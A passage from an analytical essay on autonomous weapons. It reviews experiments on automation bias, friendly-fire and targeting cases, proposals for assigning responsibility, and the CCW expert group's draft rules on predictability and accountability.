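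*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

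| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed the resulting decision about whether to kill | 62% | 67% |
| Initial identifications that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the online experiment, people's answers were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. But they still took some care. They were less willing to change an identification of civilians than one of enemies, and those who changed their answers had been less confident from the start.

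The participants' deference was also more reasonable than it looks. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a perfect adviser in 28% of rounds, or three or four out of twelve, while this robot disagreed in six. A suspicious participant might have noticed the difference, but twelve rounds without feedback provided little evidence of how reliable the robot was. Because the participants were civilians and the task did not resemble real targeting, we can't infer from these percentages how often a drone crew would defer.

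The studies' results probably differ partly because the people judging aircraft could still see the wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a symbol. The studies also differ in other ways, including the robot's manner, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, an operator who can clearly see a vehicle herself is in a much better position to judge it than one who sees only the word "tank" and a confidence score.

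### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its identification system, which is supposed to recognise friendly aircraft. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and say the units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

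According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's flight path changed.

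The Patriot crew had the power to hold fire, but little information that could have given them a reason to. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile, and the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification equipment seemed to confirm the classification. Paying closer attention to the same screen might not have helped. Waiting might have, but the crew believed a missile was coming towards their radar. Two accidents can't show how often crews catch such errors, but they show that a trained crew with authority to refuse can fail to provide an independent check.

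### When people trust the machine too little

Crews can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Douer and Meyer produced a harmless version of this error in an earlier laboratory experiment, part of their work on measuring a person's share of a decision. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so the students couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's classification of each item. Half of the students had an easy version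 of the task and half a hard one. Every student worked with both a weak classifier, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

| Student's task | Classifier | Student's share if they had used all the information perfectly | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

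Students with the hard task and the strong classifier contributed almost four times as much to the decisions as they should have. Their combined performance with the classifier corresponds to being right about 84% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following its light. They relied too much on their own judgment even though, unlike Holbrook's participants, they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

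The students were clearly involved in their decisions, but their involvement made the results worse. An armed force therefore can't treat frequent overruling as a sign of good supervision.

### AI-generated targets in Gaza

The most disputed recent case involves decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. In Gaza, Israel has used two AI systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. People decide whether to attack, and they carry out the attacks with other weapons. The case is relevant because approving a long list of recommendations resembles approving the targets that a weapon proposes.

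Israel's use of these systems is well established, but how carefully people reviewed the results is disputed. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

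Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and suggest that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They did not investigate the matter themselves, and outsiders have no review logs that could settle it.

If their explanation is right, the important decision was made higher up. A commander who accepts a list of 1,000 people, knowing that about one name in ten is wrong, has accepted about 100 wrong names, minus any that reviewers remove. A reviewer ordered to approve everyone above a certain score decides very little, even if each review takes an hour. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standing procedures can require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They blame the resulting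 errors on senior commanders rather than on automation bias in the operator.

The number of reviewers matters as well as their orders. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps used twenty people and the Maven Smart System, another decision-support system, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 Iraq war. This saves labour, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

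### Do people feel that they decided?

The *sense of agency* is psychologists' term for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. It matters for accountability because people who feel that they did not cause an outcome may take less care over it. But the feeling can be mistaken, so it is weak evidence of who controlled what.

Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel, or they can measure people's sense of agency indirectly through time perception. People tend to underestimate the delay between a voluntary action and its effect. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets chose whether to obey orders about giving someone an electric shock. They pressed a key, heard a tone up to 0.8 seconds later and estimated the delay. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

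Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes research in which people showed weaker signs of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Civilians and officer cadets did not differ significantly, which is a reason to doubt that military training protects the sense of agency. However, the orders came from people, not machines.

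In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues proposed a way to test the effect of autonomous systems. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, according to the study's preprint. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AI systems, but an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. Someone may therefore feel closely tied to a grave act and still say the machine was partly responsible.

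*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. It recommends systems that encourage people to reflect on their actions and judge their responsibility deliberately. A deployer who launches an autonomous munition is in a similar position, so she can't rely on instinct to know that its strikes are her doing.

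People's own accounts may not show whether they thought for themselves. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who saw an AI's reasoning used it as a guide to the correct answer but did not feel that they had given up control. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, nobody advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have reached their own conclusions or found reasons for a view the robot had suggested.

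### Taking the blame without control

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of available choices affects how responsible people feel. The 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one.

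Participants with only one available action made better and faster decisions than those with more, but felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ in how responsible they felt. All participants could refuse every action offered, but those with one action did so in only about 3% of decisions, and those with more did so even less often. Refusing would not have saved the drone, and Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice.

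The last emergency was designed to end in a crash whatever participants did, so that all of them would experience one before they answered questions about responsibility. Even so, people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. This suggests that an interface can make people feel responsible without giving them control, although the participants were novices and nobody was in danger.

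When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody seems to deserve the blame.

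*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone to clear a room before soldiers enter. The drone misclassifies someone in a fraction of a second and kills them. An inquiry could find that the commander was supervising the drone and failed to stop it, but blaming the commander for that would be unfair because no human could have reacted in time. The commander may still be to blame for sending such a drone into a room that could contain civilians.

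The evidence on whether people blame humans more than machines is mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which participants judged a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which participants judged the automated crash more harshly. In a third, about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child, participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but held artificial agents about equally responsible for either choice. If operators expect their superiors to blame them more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, they have a reason to let doubtful attacks go ahead.

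Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. An operator who ignored a clear picture of a school bus for two minutes had control and failed to use it. To determine whether an operator is at fault or a scapegoat, an inquiry should ask what a careful person could have seen and done in the time available.

### Schwarz's objection

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better supervision can solve the problem. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, she describes three limits on human control, which tighten as weapons rely more on AI.

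The first limit on human control is cognitive. Schwarz draws on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. People tend to reason automatically when they work with machines, especially fast ones. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, fits fragments of information into a familiar story and overlooks missing evidence. The second limit concerns knowledge. An AI system works only with what it can represent as data, so it has difficulty with fluid matters such as friendship and enmity. Its users may also be unable to examine how it reached a result. The third limit is time. Automatic ship defences such as Phalanx detect, assess and respond to a threat within seconds, so people have little chance to intervene after activating them.

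Schwarz concludes that lawmakers may find "meaningful human control" useful but should not assume that people can remain moral agents in decisions made with autonomous weapons. She presents this as a doubt rather than something she has proved, and allows that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit. But she worries that users of AI may never understand the system well enough to recognise its failures.

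The cadets usually resisted the machine's wrong advice even with only seconds to decide, which counts against a general claim that people can't. But they faced a simple question and could check the answer by eye. Schwarz's argument is stronger when a system combines thousands of pieces of data into a score that nobody can check. She is also clearly right that Phalanx leaves no time to deliberate about each incoming missile. However, a captain can consider beforehand whether to switch the gun on and what else is nearby. Her argument is therefore much stronger against supervision during an attack than against decisions made before one.

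### What helps?

Training is the most commonly proposed remedy, and the West Point results give it some support. It probably needs to include practice with a system that fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A weapon with an excellent record may therefore be the hardest to supervise. Trainees may also learn the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

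Extra time is useful if people can learn something in it. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed. The Patriot crew would probably have received a new classification if they had waited. A designer who wants to give operators ten more seconds should ask what new information they will get in that time.

Interfaces can also make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its view, or showing that view only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. However, Holbrook's own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is evidently not enough for people who can't check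 their answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that prompt people to verify the advice independently. They add that some explanations of an AI's output can increase misplaced trust.

The evidence for requiring operators to give reasons is weaker. Faas and colleagues asked participants to explain their reasoning after each decision, and the answers showed that they remained engaged and understood the task. But every group answered these questions, so the experiment can't show that explaining improved anyone's judgement. A useful rule would require operators to record some evidence for an attack, other than the machine's recommendation, before approving it. That would take time, but it would reveal when there was no other evidence.

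### Which forms of involvement are nominal?

An operator who approves an attack makes a real decision if she has relevant information of her own, enough time to use it and real freedom to refuse. The information could come from a camera view of the target vehicle, but not from a second screen that repeats the weapon's classification. Her freedom to refuse depends partly on how her superiors treat people who cancel attacks that turn out to have been justified. An operator who lacks any of these things may decide very little, even if the attack cannot proceed until she acts.

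Live supervision needs the same conditions, and the operator must also notice the problem without being asked for a decision. The experiments on advice about targets leave this ability largely untested. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure errors of omission. The cadets' good results are therefore not proof that people can watch a weapon for hours and intervene at the right moment.

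They could test this by planting errors in simulated missions and counting how many each operator stops. If an operator misses all 20 planted errors, the calculation used earlier for weapons gives an upper bound on the proportion she can stop. Solving (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 14%, so with 95% confidence she stops no more than about one error in seven. Her commander should then plan the mission as if nobody were supervising it. A good score would be less conclusive, because operators who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

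None of these experiments tested commanders who plan a mission and set a weapon's limits. Such commanders usually have more time than operators and can ask for maps, test reports and a second opinion, so they are better placed to make a real decision. But they can also accept a recommended plan without reading it, and we can't infer how often they do from experiments on students and cadets who had seconds to judge a target.

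## Can either aim be met without the other?

A commander who studies a weapon, limits it tightly and answers for the attack meets both aims, so her case can't show whether predictability and accountability depend on each other. Cases where one or both are missing are more useful.

| | Someone answers for the effects | Nobody answers for the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Effects predictable | A captain far out at sea sets the ship's defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles | A munition destroys exactly what its settings describe, but a different office chose each setting |
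| Effects unpredictable | An officer releases a munition over a town, knowing that nobody has tested it in towns | A robot vessel that hunts warships sinks a cruise ship, although everyone involved took proper care |

The captain's case resembles that of a commander using Aegis, a system on American warships that can engage more than 100 targets at once. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, explains that the commander chooses among Aegis's four levels of autonomy for each kind of threat. The commander has therefore decided when the system may fire by itself, even without making every decision to fire.

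The munition in the top right cell attacks every radar that transmits on certain frequencies inside a set area for twenty minutes, and it has never hit anything else. One office chooses the frequencies, a second draws the area, a third sets the flight time, and a duty officer launches the munition on schedule. It destroys a weather radar at a civilian airport, which is inside the area and uses one of the listed frequencies. Anyone who saw all the settings together could have predicted this, but nobody has the job of checking them together. A general may be to blame for organising the work this way. But unless a rule makes someone answer for the whole attack, each office can truthfully say it did its part correctly.

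People can be accountable for a strike whose outcome they couldn't predict. Suppose an officer launches an autonomous munition into a town without knowing what it will hit. If it hits a market, we can still blame her, because she was aware of her uncertainty and launched it anyway.

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagines a vessel armed with torpedoes that patrols a region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. If the vessel sinks a cruise ship and nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, a court can't convict anyone under existing international criminal law.

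### Judging human control by its results

Davidovic argues that a human should be in the loop only where this improves the results. She shares the aims of people who want human control, including fewer civilian deaths and someone to hold responsible, but doubts that having a human in the loop always advances those aims.

She starts with cases in which a person makes the weapon work less well. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE) is an American programme for groups of drones supervised by one person, who draws the area to search, confirms the targets and authorises the attack. But if hundreds of drones exchange information and change course, nobody may be able to understand why they recommend a target. If tests show that the system is safer without a person, it is hard to justify keeping one on safety grounds.

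She also argues that testing can make control an illusion. Suppose a system correctly identifies a target, but the people testing it lose confidence whenever an object that looks like a school bus is nearby. The developers hide the misleading object because they find that testers then agree with the system more often. They keep changing the display and the training until operators reliably accept the right answer. She doubts how much control the operators have by then.

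Developers also have to decide which results count. Suppose, for example, the system recommends 1,000 attacks and 5 of them are wrong.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that operators stop | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Right recommendations that operators reject | 100 of 995 | 10 of 995 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 101 | 14 |
| Wrongful attacks | 1 | 4 |

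The change makes the operators far more accurate, but wrongful attacks rise from one to four. If missing a real target does little harm, the developers have made the system worse.

Davidovic's last argument is that choosing one target is not morally different from describing a class of targets on equally good information. A guard might shoot someone who approaches a base in enemy uniform with a rocket launcher. An automatic defence could apply the same description to everyone who approaches. She thinks the only moral difference is which works better. Her argument is persuasive if the information is equally good. But the guard sees the person when deciding to shoot, whereas whoever wrote the description had to anticipate that someone might drop the launcher and surrender.

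Jensen's view that the law doesn't require human judgement in selecting targets fits this position well. However, an attack's legality depends on what the commander expected as well as on the results.

One can also use just war theory, rather than adding up lives saved and lost, to give responsibility less importance. The theory does not allow an army to violate one person's rights merely because others would gain more. Simpson and Müller (2016) take this approach in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, noting that most defenders of autonomous weapons have argued from consequences. They conclude that the crucial moral question is not one of responsibility. If, as they have suggested, what matters is how fairly a weapon distributes risk, people still need to predict its effects but don't always need someone to blame.

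But the radar munition's good record will last only if someone notices the airport strike, finds the fault in the settings and has the authority to correct it. People who never have to explain a bad strike have less reason to do this work. A weapon can therefore be predictable today without accountability, but it may not stay predictable.

Even a reliable weapon and a human decision don't guarantee accountability. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The weapon behaved predictably, but the people using it misjudged whom to attack. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack by Islamic State, then called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved two senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

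### Accepting responsibility in advance

Several proposals are meant to secure accountability even if the weapon stays unpredictable. In the *moral gambit*, the people who design, build and deploy an autonomous weapon freely accept moral responsibility in advance for everything it does, including what nobody could foresee. A superior can't order them to accept it, and it doesn't come with holding an office, unlike the "blank check" responsibility that a senior official might accept. They also need to understand the weapon and how it could fail, so armed forces should buy models whose workings people can follow, keep records of their development and audit their use.

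The proposal covers only non-lethal weapons, because nobody may gamble with other people's lives, including soldiers'. Soldiers may accept that the enemy can kill them, but only deliberately and within the rules, not through a failed gamble. The proposal classifies weapons by purpose, so a munition meant only to destroy equipment would count as non-lethal even though it might kill someone. Its users would have to minimize that risk.

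Victims would know who had accepted responsibility and could demand an explanation. The proposal also calls for procedures to repair harm but doesn't specify who would pay or how much.

Accountability could give people too little incentive to be careful, or too much. A critic of the proposal cites the Kabul strike as evidence that armed forces may let people accept responsibility without making them face consequences. The critic also fears that people who do face consequences will become too cautious. Fear of blame had this effect at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s. Reviewers there were ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander might likewise decide not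 to use an autonomous weapon even when it would save civilians.

It is fairer to blame someone who agreed to take the blame than to blame someone for their rank alone, provided that they could have refused without ruining their career. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. A man who promises to pay for whatever his neighbour's dog breaks owes the money for a broken vase but isn't guilty of breaking it. Similarly, a deployer can accept a duty to explain, apologise or resign, but whether she deserves blame still depends on whether she was right to take the risk.

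### Sharing responsibility

Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, proposes sharing responsibility among everyone who knowingly takes part. He holds each member of an army responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the result, rather than treating the army as a single mind that bears guilt.

He gives the example of a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report using close-up drone video, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each contributes to a shared end that none could achieve alone, so all are jointly responsible for the killing.

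According to Miller, unpredictability does not remove this responsibility. Political leaders and commanders are responsible for the harm if they deploy a weapon that they knew, or should have known, might cause great harm in unpredictable ways. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Institutions can also create new duties by redesigning people's roles. For instance, an army could require one officer to check all the radar munition's settings together and to answer for that check.

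Miller suggests that a military unit could be criminally liable for a very bad outcome, even if many of its members contributed only a little. The unit would include people who failed to stop or report others. Its punishment would depend largely on how serious the outcome was, and commanders could be punished more severely than their subordinates. Victims would then have several people to question, and might see convictions.

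Because everyone in the unit could face punishment, such a rule would give people a reason to watch for each other's mistakes, but also a reason to help hide them. It is fair to people who knew about the danger and could have acted, but much less fair to an engineer who worked on one component and did not know how the army would use it. On Miller's account, an action is joint because the participants share an end, and that engineer may not share it.

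His proposal also relies on more predictability than it might seem to. He lists conditions that could make a learning weapon acceptable, including a small payload, a short range, no learning during the mission and no civilians nearby. He would prohibit lethal weapons that nobody can override.

### Making the state pay

Crootof would leave individual guilt to criminal law and make states pay for the harm. Tort law deals with civil wrongs, such as a careless driver's damage to another car, for which the injured person can claim compensation. By analogy, she uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of IHL for which a state is responsible. A state would be strictly liable for war torts caused by its autonomous weapons, meaning it would have to pay even if everyone had taken proper care. It could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

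The idea that states should pay is old. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* quotes the 1907 Hague Convention, which made a state that broke the rules of war liable for compensation "if the case demands". Crootof adds strict liability because victims can rarely prove that someone was careless with a complex weapon, and because these weapons remain dangerous even when used carefully.

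Strict liability affects how often a state uses a weapon as well as how carefully. Suppose that one more mission is worth $150,000 to an army and leads on average to $200,000 in civilian claims, however carefully the army plans it. If the army must pay only for negligence and has planned the mission carefully, it owes nothing and has a reason to launch, whereas under strict liability it would lose $50,000 on average.

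This assumes that states respond to costs much as companies do. A state fighting for survival might not, and a rich one might pay compensation and carry on. According to a newspaper report that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million to civilian victims in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007, very little compared with the cost of those wars.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that a state can compensate victims' families without agreement about fault. Crootof writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, which contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof suggests that states might accept responsibility more readily if paying did not imply a crime.

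The families had waited eight years, and other victims might have no court to go to. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN member states accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. She therefore proposes a special tribunal where independent representatives could bring claims for victims. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues that a permanent route to compensation would reach more people than bodies set up for one conflict, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine.

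Many civilians would still receive nothing under the 2016 proposal, because an attack can harm them without violating the law. According to Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, international law requires no compensation for lawful harm, and victims of unlawful attacks often go unpaid too. In a later article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes making states pay for both. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that such a rule would probably disrupt the existing balance of interests in the laws of war. For example, it would give an attacker a stronger reason to spare civilians but could also give the defender a reason to keep civilians close to its weapons.

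Strict liability is fairly easy to justify to the state that pays, because it chose the weapon and gained from using it. But strict liability can't replace criminal punishment, because it doesn't require finding any individual at fault.

### Stricter duties for commanders

The remaining proposal is to hold commanders to a stricter criminal standard. Existing command responsibility rarely helps, because a weapon can't commit the underlying crime. Crootof considers a revised rule that would punish a commander who controls an autonomous weapon, has reason to know that it tends to break the law and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent this. She says such proposals amount to making negligence a war crime. One version, by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, would hold the officials who buy weapons accountable for foreseeable failures in the review process.

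Crootof rejects treating negligence as a war crime. Because fatal accidents are common in war, she thinks this would make every commander a war criminal, and "if everyone is a criminal, no one is". Prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. She also thinks a rule for autonomous weapons would be hard to confine to them, since a careless artillery strike can kill just as many people. Finally, she considers it unjust to punish someone for a machine's independent and unpredictable actions.

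Crootof's objection is stronger against punishing commanders who are not at fault than against punishing gross carelessness, such as ignoring repeated reports that a weapon attacks buses. She notes that American military law punishes some negligent killings, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. A narrower rule could punish commanders for failing to set a time limit, keep records or suspend a weapon after an unexplained strike. Such a rule would be fair even if the weapon were unpredictable, because commanders can control whether they do these things.

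A stricter standard would give victims a chance of seeing someone convicted, but would not by itself compensate them. It would also give commanders a reason to investigate a weapon's faults before using it. But if they thought one bad strike could send them to prison, they might avoid even weapons that harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

The cruise ship is a hard test for all four proposals, since nobody involved was careless.

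| Proposal | Who answers for the cruise ship? | What do the families get? | What must someone have been able to foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral gambit | Nobody can validly accept responsibility, because the vessel is lethal and its use is forbidden | Nothing from the gambit itself | That the vessel might do something unforeseen |
| Joint responsibility | Anyone who knowingly helped to deploy a dangerously unpredictable vessel, if there was such a person | People to question and perhaps punish | That its effects might be harmful and unpredictable |
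| War torts | The state | Compensation | Nothing |
| Negligence as a war crime | Nobody | Nothing | A danger that reasonable care would have revealed |

Only the proposal for war torts promises the families something when nobody is at fault.

### When the two aims conflict

An armed force that wants both aims may still have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Suppose the commander of the munition on the road adds an operator who has a minute to approve or cancel each strike. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so the munition may strike it in a place that nobody examined. The commander also can't say how many vehicles the mission will destroy if one operator cancels half of all strikes and another cancels none. But an operator who can only cancel strikes never adds a target, so the veto mainly makes the military result less certain.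 A veto is more dangerous on a ship under missile attack, where one wrongly cancelled shot could kill the crew.

Automation creates the opposite problem when it leaves a person with nothing to decide. Miller describes a warship under attack by a squadron of manned aircraft, with no civilians nearby. Nobody can judge each aircraft in time, but someone can stop the whole engagement, and is responsible for failing to do so when the situation requires it. In his second case, a lone suicide attacker is bringing a massively destructive bomb to a city, with civilians close to the attacker. An operator could physically override the automatic defence but would have no time to judge reliably first. Miller calls this a moral dilemma and holds the commanders who decided to use the system responsible for the result.

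In both cases the important decision comes earlier, when commanders choose to rely on the system. This can preserve accountability without slowing the weapon down. But a single decision may then cover many attacks, so commanders need to consider the possible mistakes more thoroughly than an operator who judges one target. An override that an operator can't use sensibly may cause delay and inconsistency without adding a real human decision.

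The threat of punishment can also make weapons harder to predict. Engineers and commanders depend on honest reports to estimate error rates. An operator who reports that she almost let a munition hit a bus gives them useful data, but she may also incriminate herself. If operators stay silent, the weapon will seem safer than it is. Armed forces could reduce this conflict by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes and punishing those who conceal them.

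### What blame and compensation require

People can deserve blame for harm from an unpredictable weapon, as the officer in the town case does. Blame requires that a person knew, or could reasonably have found out, enough about the danger to have a reason to act differently. The people who deployed the robot vessel had no such warning about the cruise ship.

Knowing only that any weapon might err doesn't warn a commander about a particular weapon. Crootof points out that commanders also know that any soldier might commit a crime, and we don't treat this as a warning about a particular soldier. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that at least one person can usually be held responsible when weapons of a common kind commit war crimes. It concedes that responsibility is less clear for some accidents, but says that these are no reason to prefer guns and missiles.

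Predictability is not enough for blame either. Someone could have predicted the strike on the airport's radar, but no single person had both the information and the job of acting on it. A commander may also correctly predict that an attack will kill two civilians and still deserve no blame, because the attack is lawful and she has no less harmful alternative.

If a state is strictly liable, it owes compensation whether or not anyone foresaw the harm or was at fault. Victims still have to show whose weapon harmed them, which may be difficult if two armies are using similar munitions over the same road. Records of each weapon's position and attacks would help far more with this than proof of what its commander expected. States would still benefit from prediction, because they could use reliable estimates of civilian harm to work out how much they were likely to owe and which weapons were too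 costly to use.

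## What have states agreed about prediction and accountability?

Several of these proposals would need new international rules. States discuss such rules mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which negotiates on autonomous weapons under the CCW. The treaty's members created the group in 2016 and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every member may take part, and the ICRC and campaign groups can speak as observers.

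In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Over the next three years the group held 30 days of formal meetings under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who revised a draft called the "rolling text" as states commented on it.

The group works by consensus, so any member can block wording that all the others support. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. But the rule also means that Russia and the United States, which both oppose new binding rules, have at least tolerated every text the group has adopted.

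### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), dated 18 December, uses the CCW's term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The term covers much the same weapons as AWS, because the draft also applies it to systems that only damage objects.

On prediction, the draft prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The ban depends on where a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, so it might prohibit using a munition over a town but not over open sea.

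The draft then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission by itself, including through machine learning during the mission;
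- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

In the road example, the commander follows the first measure if she restricts the munition to tracked vehicles, one stretch of road, twelve minutes and two attacks. However, the draft contains no figures, so four hours and fifty attacks would also count as limits. The draft requires only that people can "adequately" anticipate the effects.

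States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They should reduce automation bias, train commanders and operators in what the weapon can and can't do, and give them interfaces they can understand.

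The draft comes close to the argument that human control has two aims. It calls for "those responsible for their use" to be able to anticipate the weapons' effects, and doesn't require anyone to approve each target. But under the draft, states only "should" set the limits that make effects foreseeable, whereas they "must" ensure individual accountability. That duty goes no further than their existing obligations under IHL, so if current law doesn't allow a court to convict a careless commander, the draft would not change that.

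### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An earlier rolling text had also called on states to ensure that the effects of LAWS are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December draft omitted this clause. The chair presented his changes to observers online on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Human Rights Watch asked him to restore the clause because it considered these properties essential to meaningful control. In March, Stop Killer Robots argued that people also need these properties to understand a weapon's effects.

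The clause was back in the draft for the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September. It now covered both how the weapon functions and what effects it has. The chair had also removed "adequately" because delegations found it ambiguous. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one morning's debate, shows how differently states viewed the clause.

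Pakistan gave the fullest defence of keeping predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the draft. The draft required people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do so only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then behaves consistently, which requires reliability. After an attack, nobody can investigate properly or hold an individual to account without being able to trace and explain what happened. The four properties therefore connect the provisions on human judgement to those on accountability. Brazil, Ireland and the ICRC supported keeping them for similar reasons.

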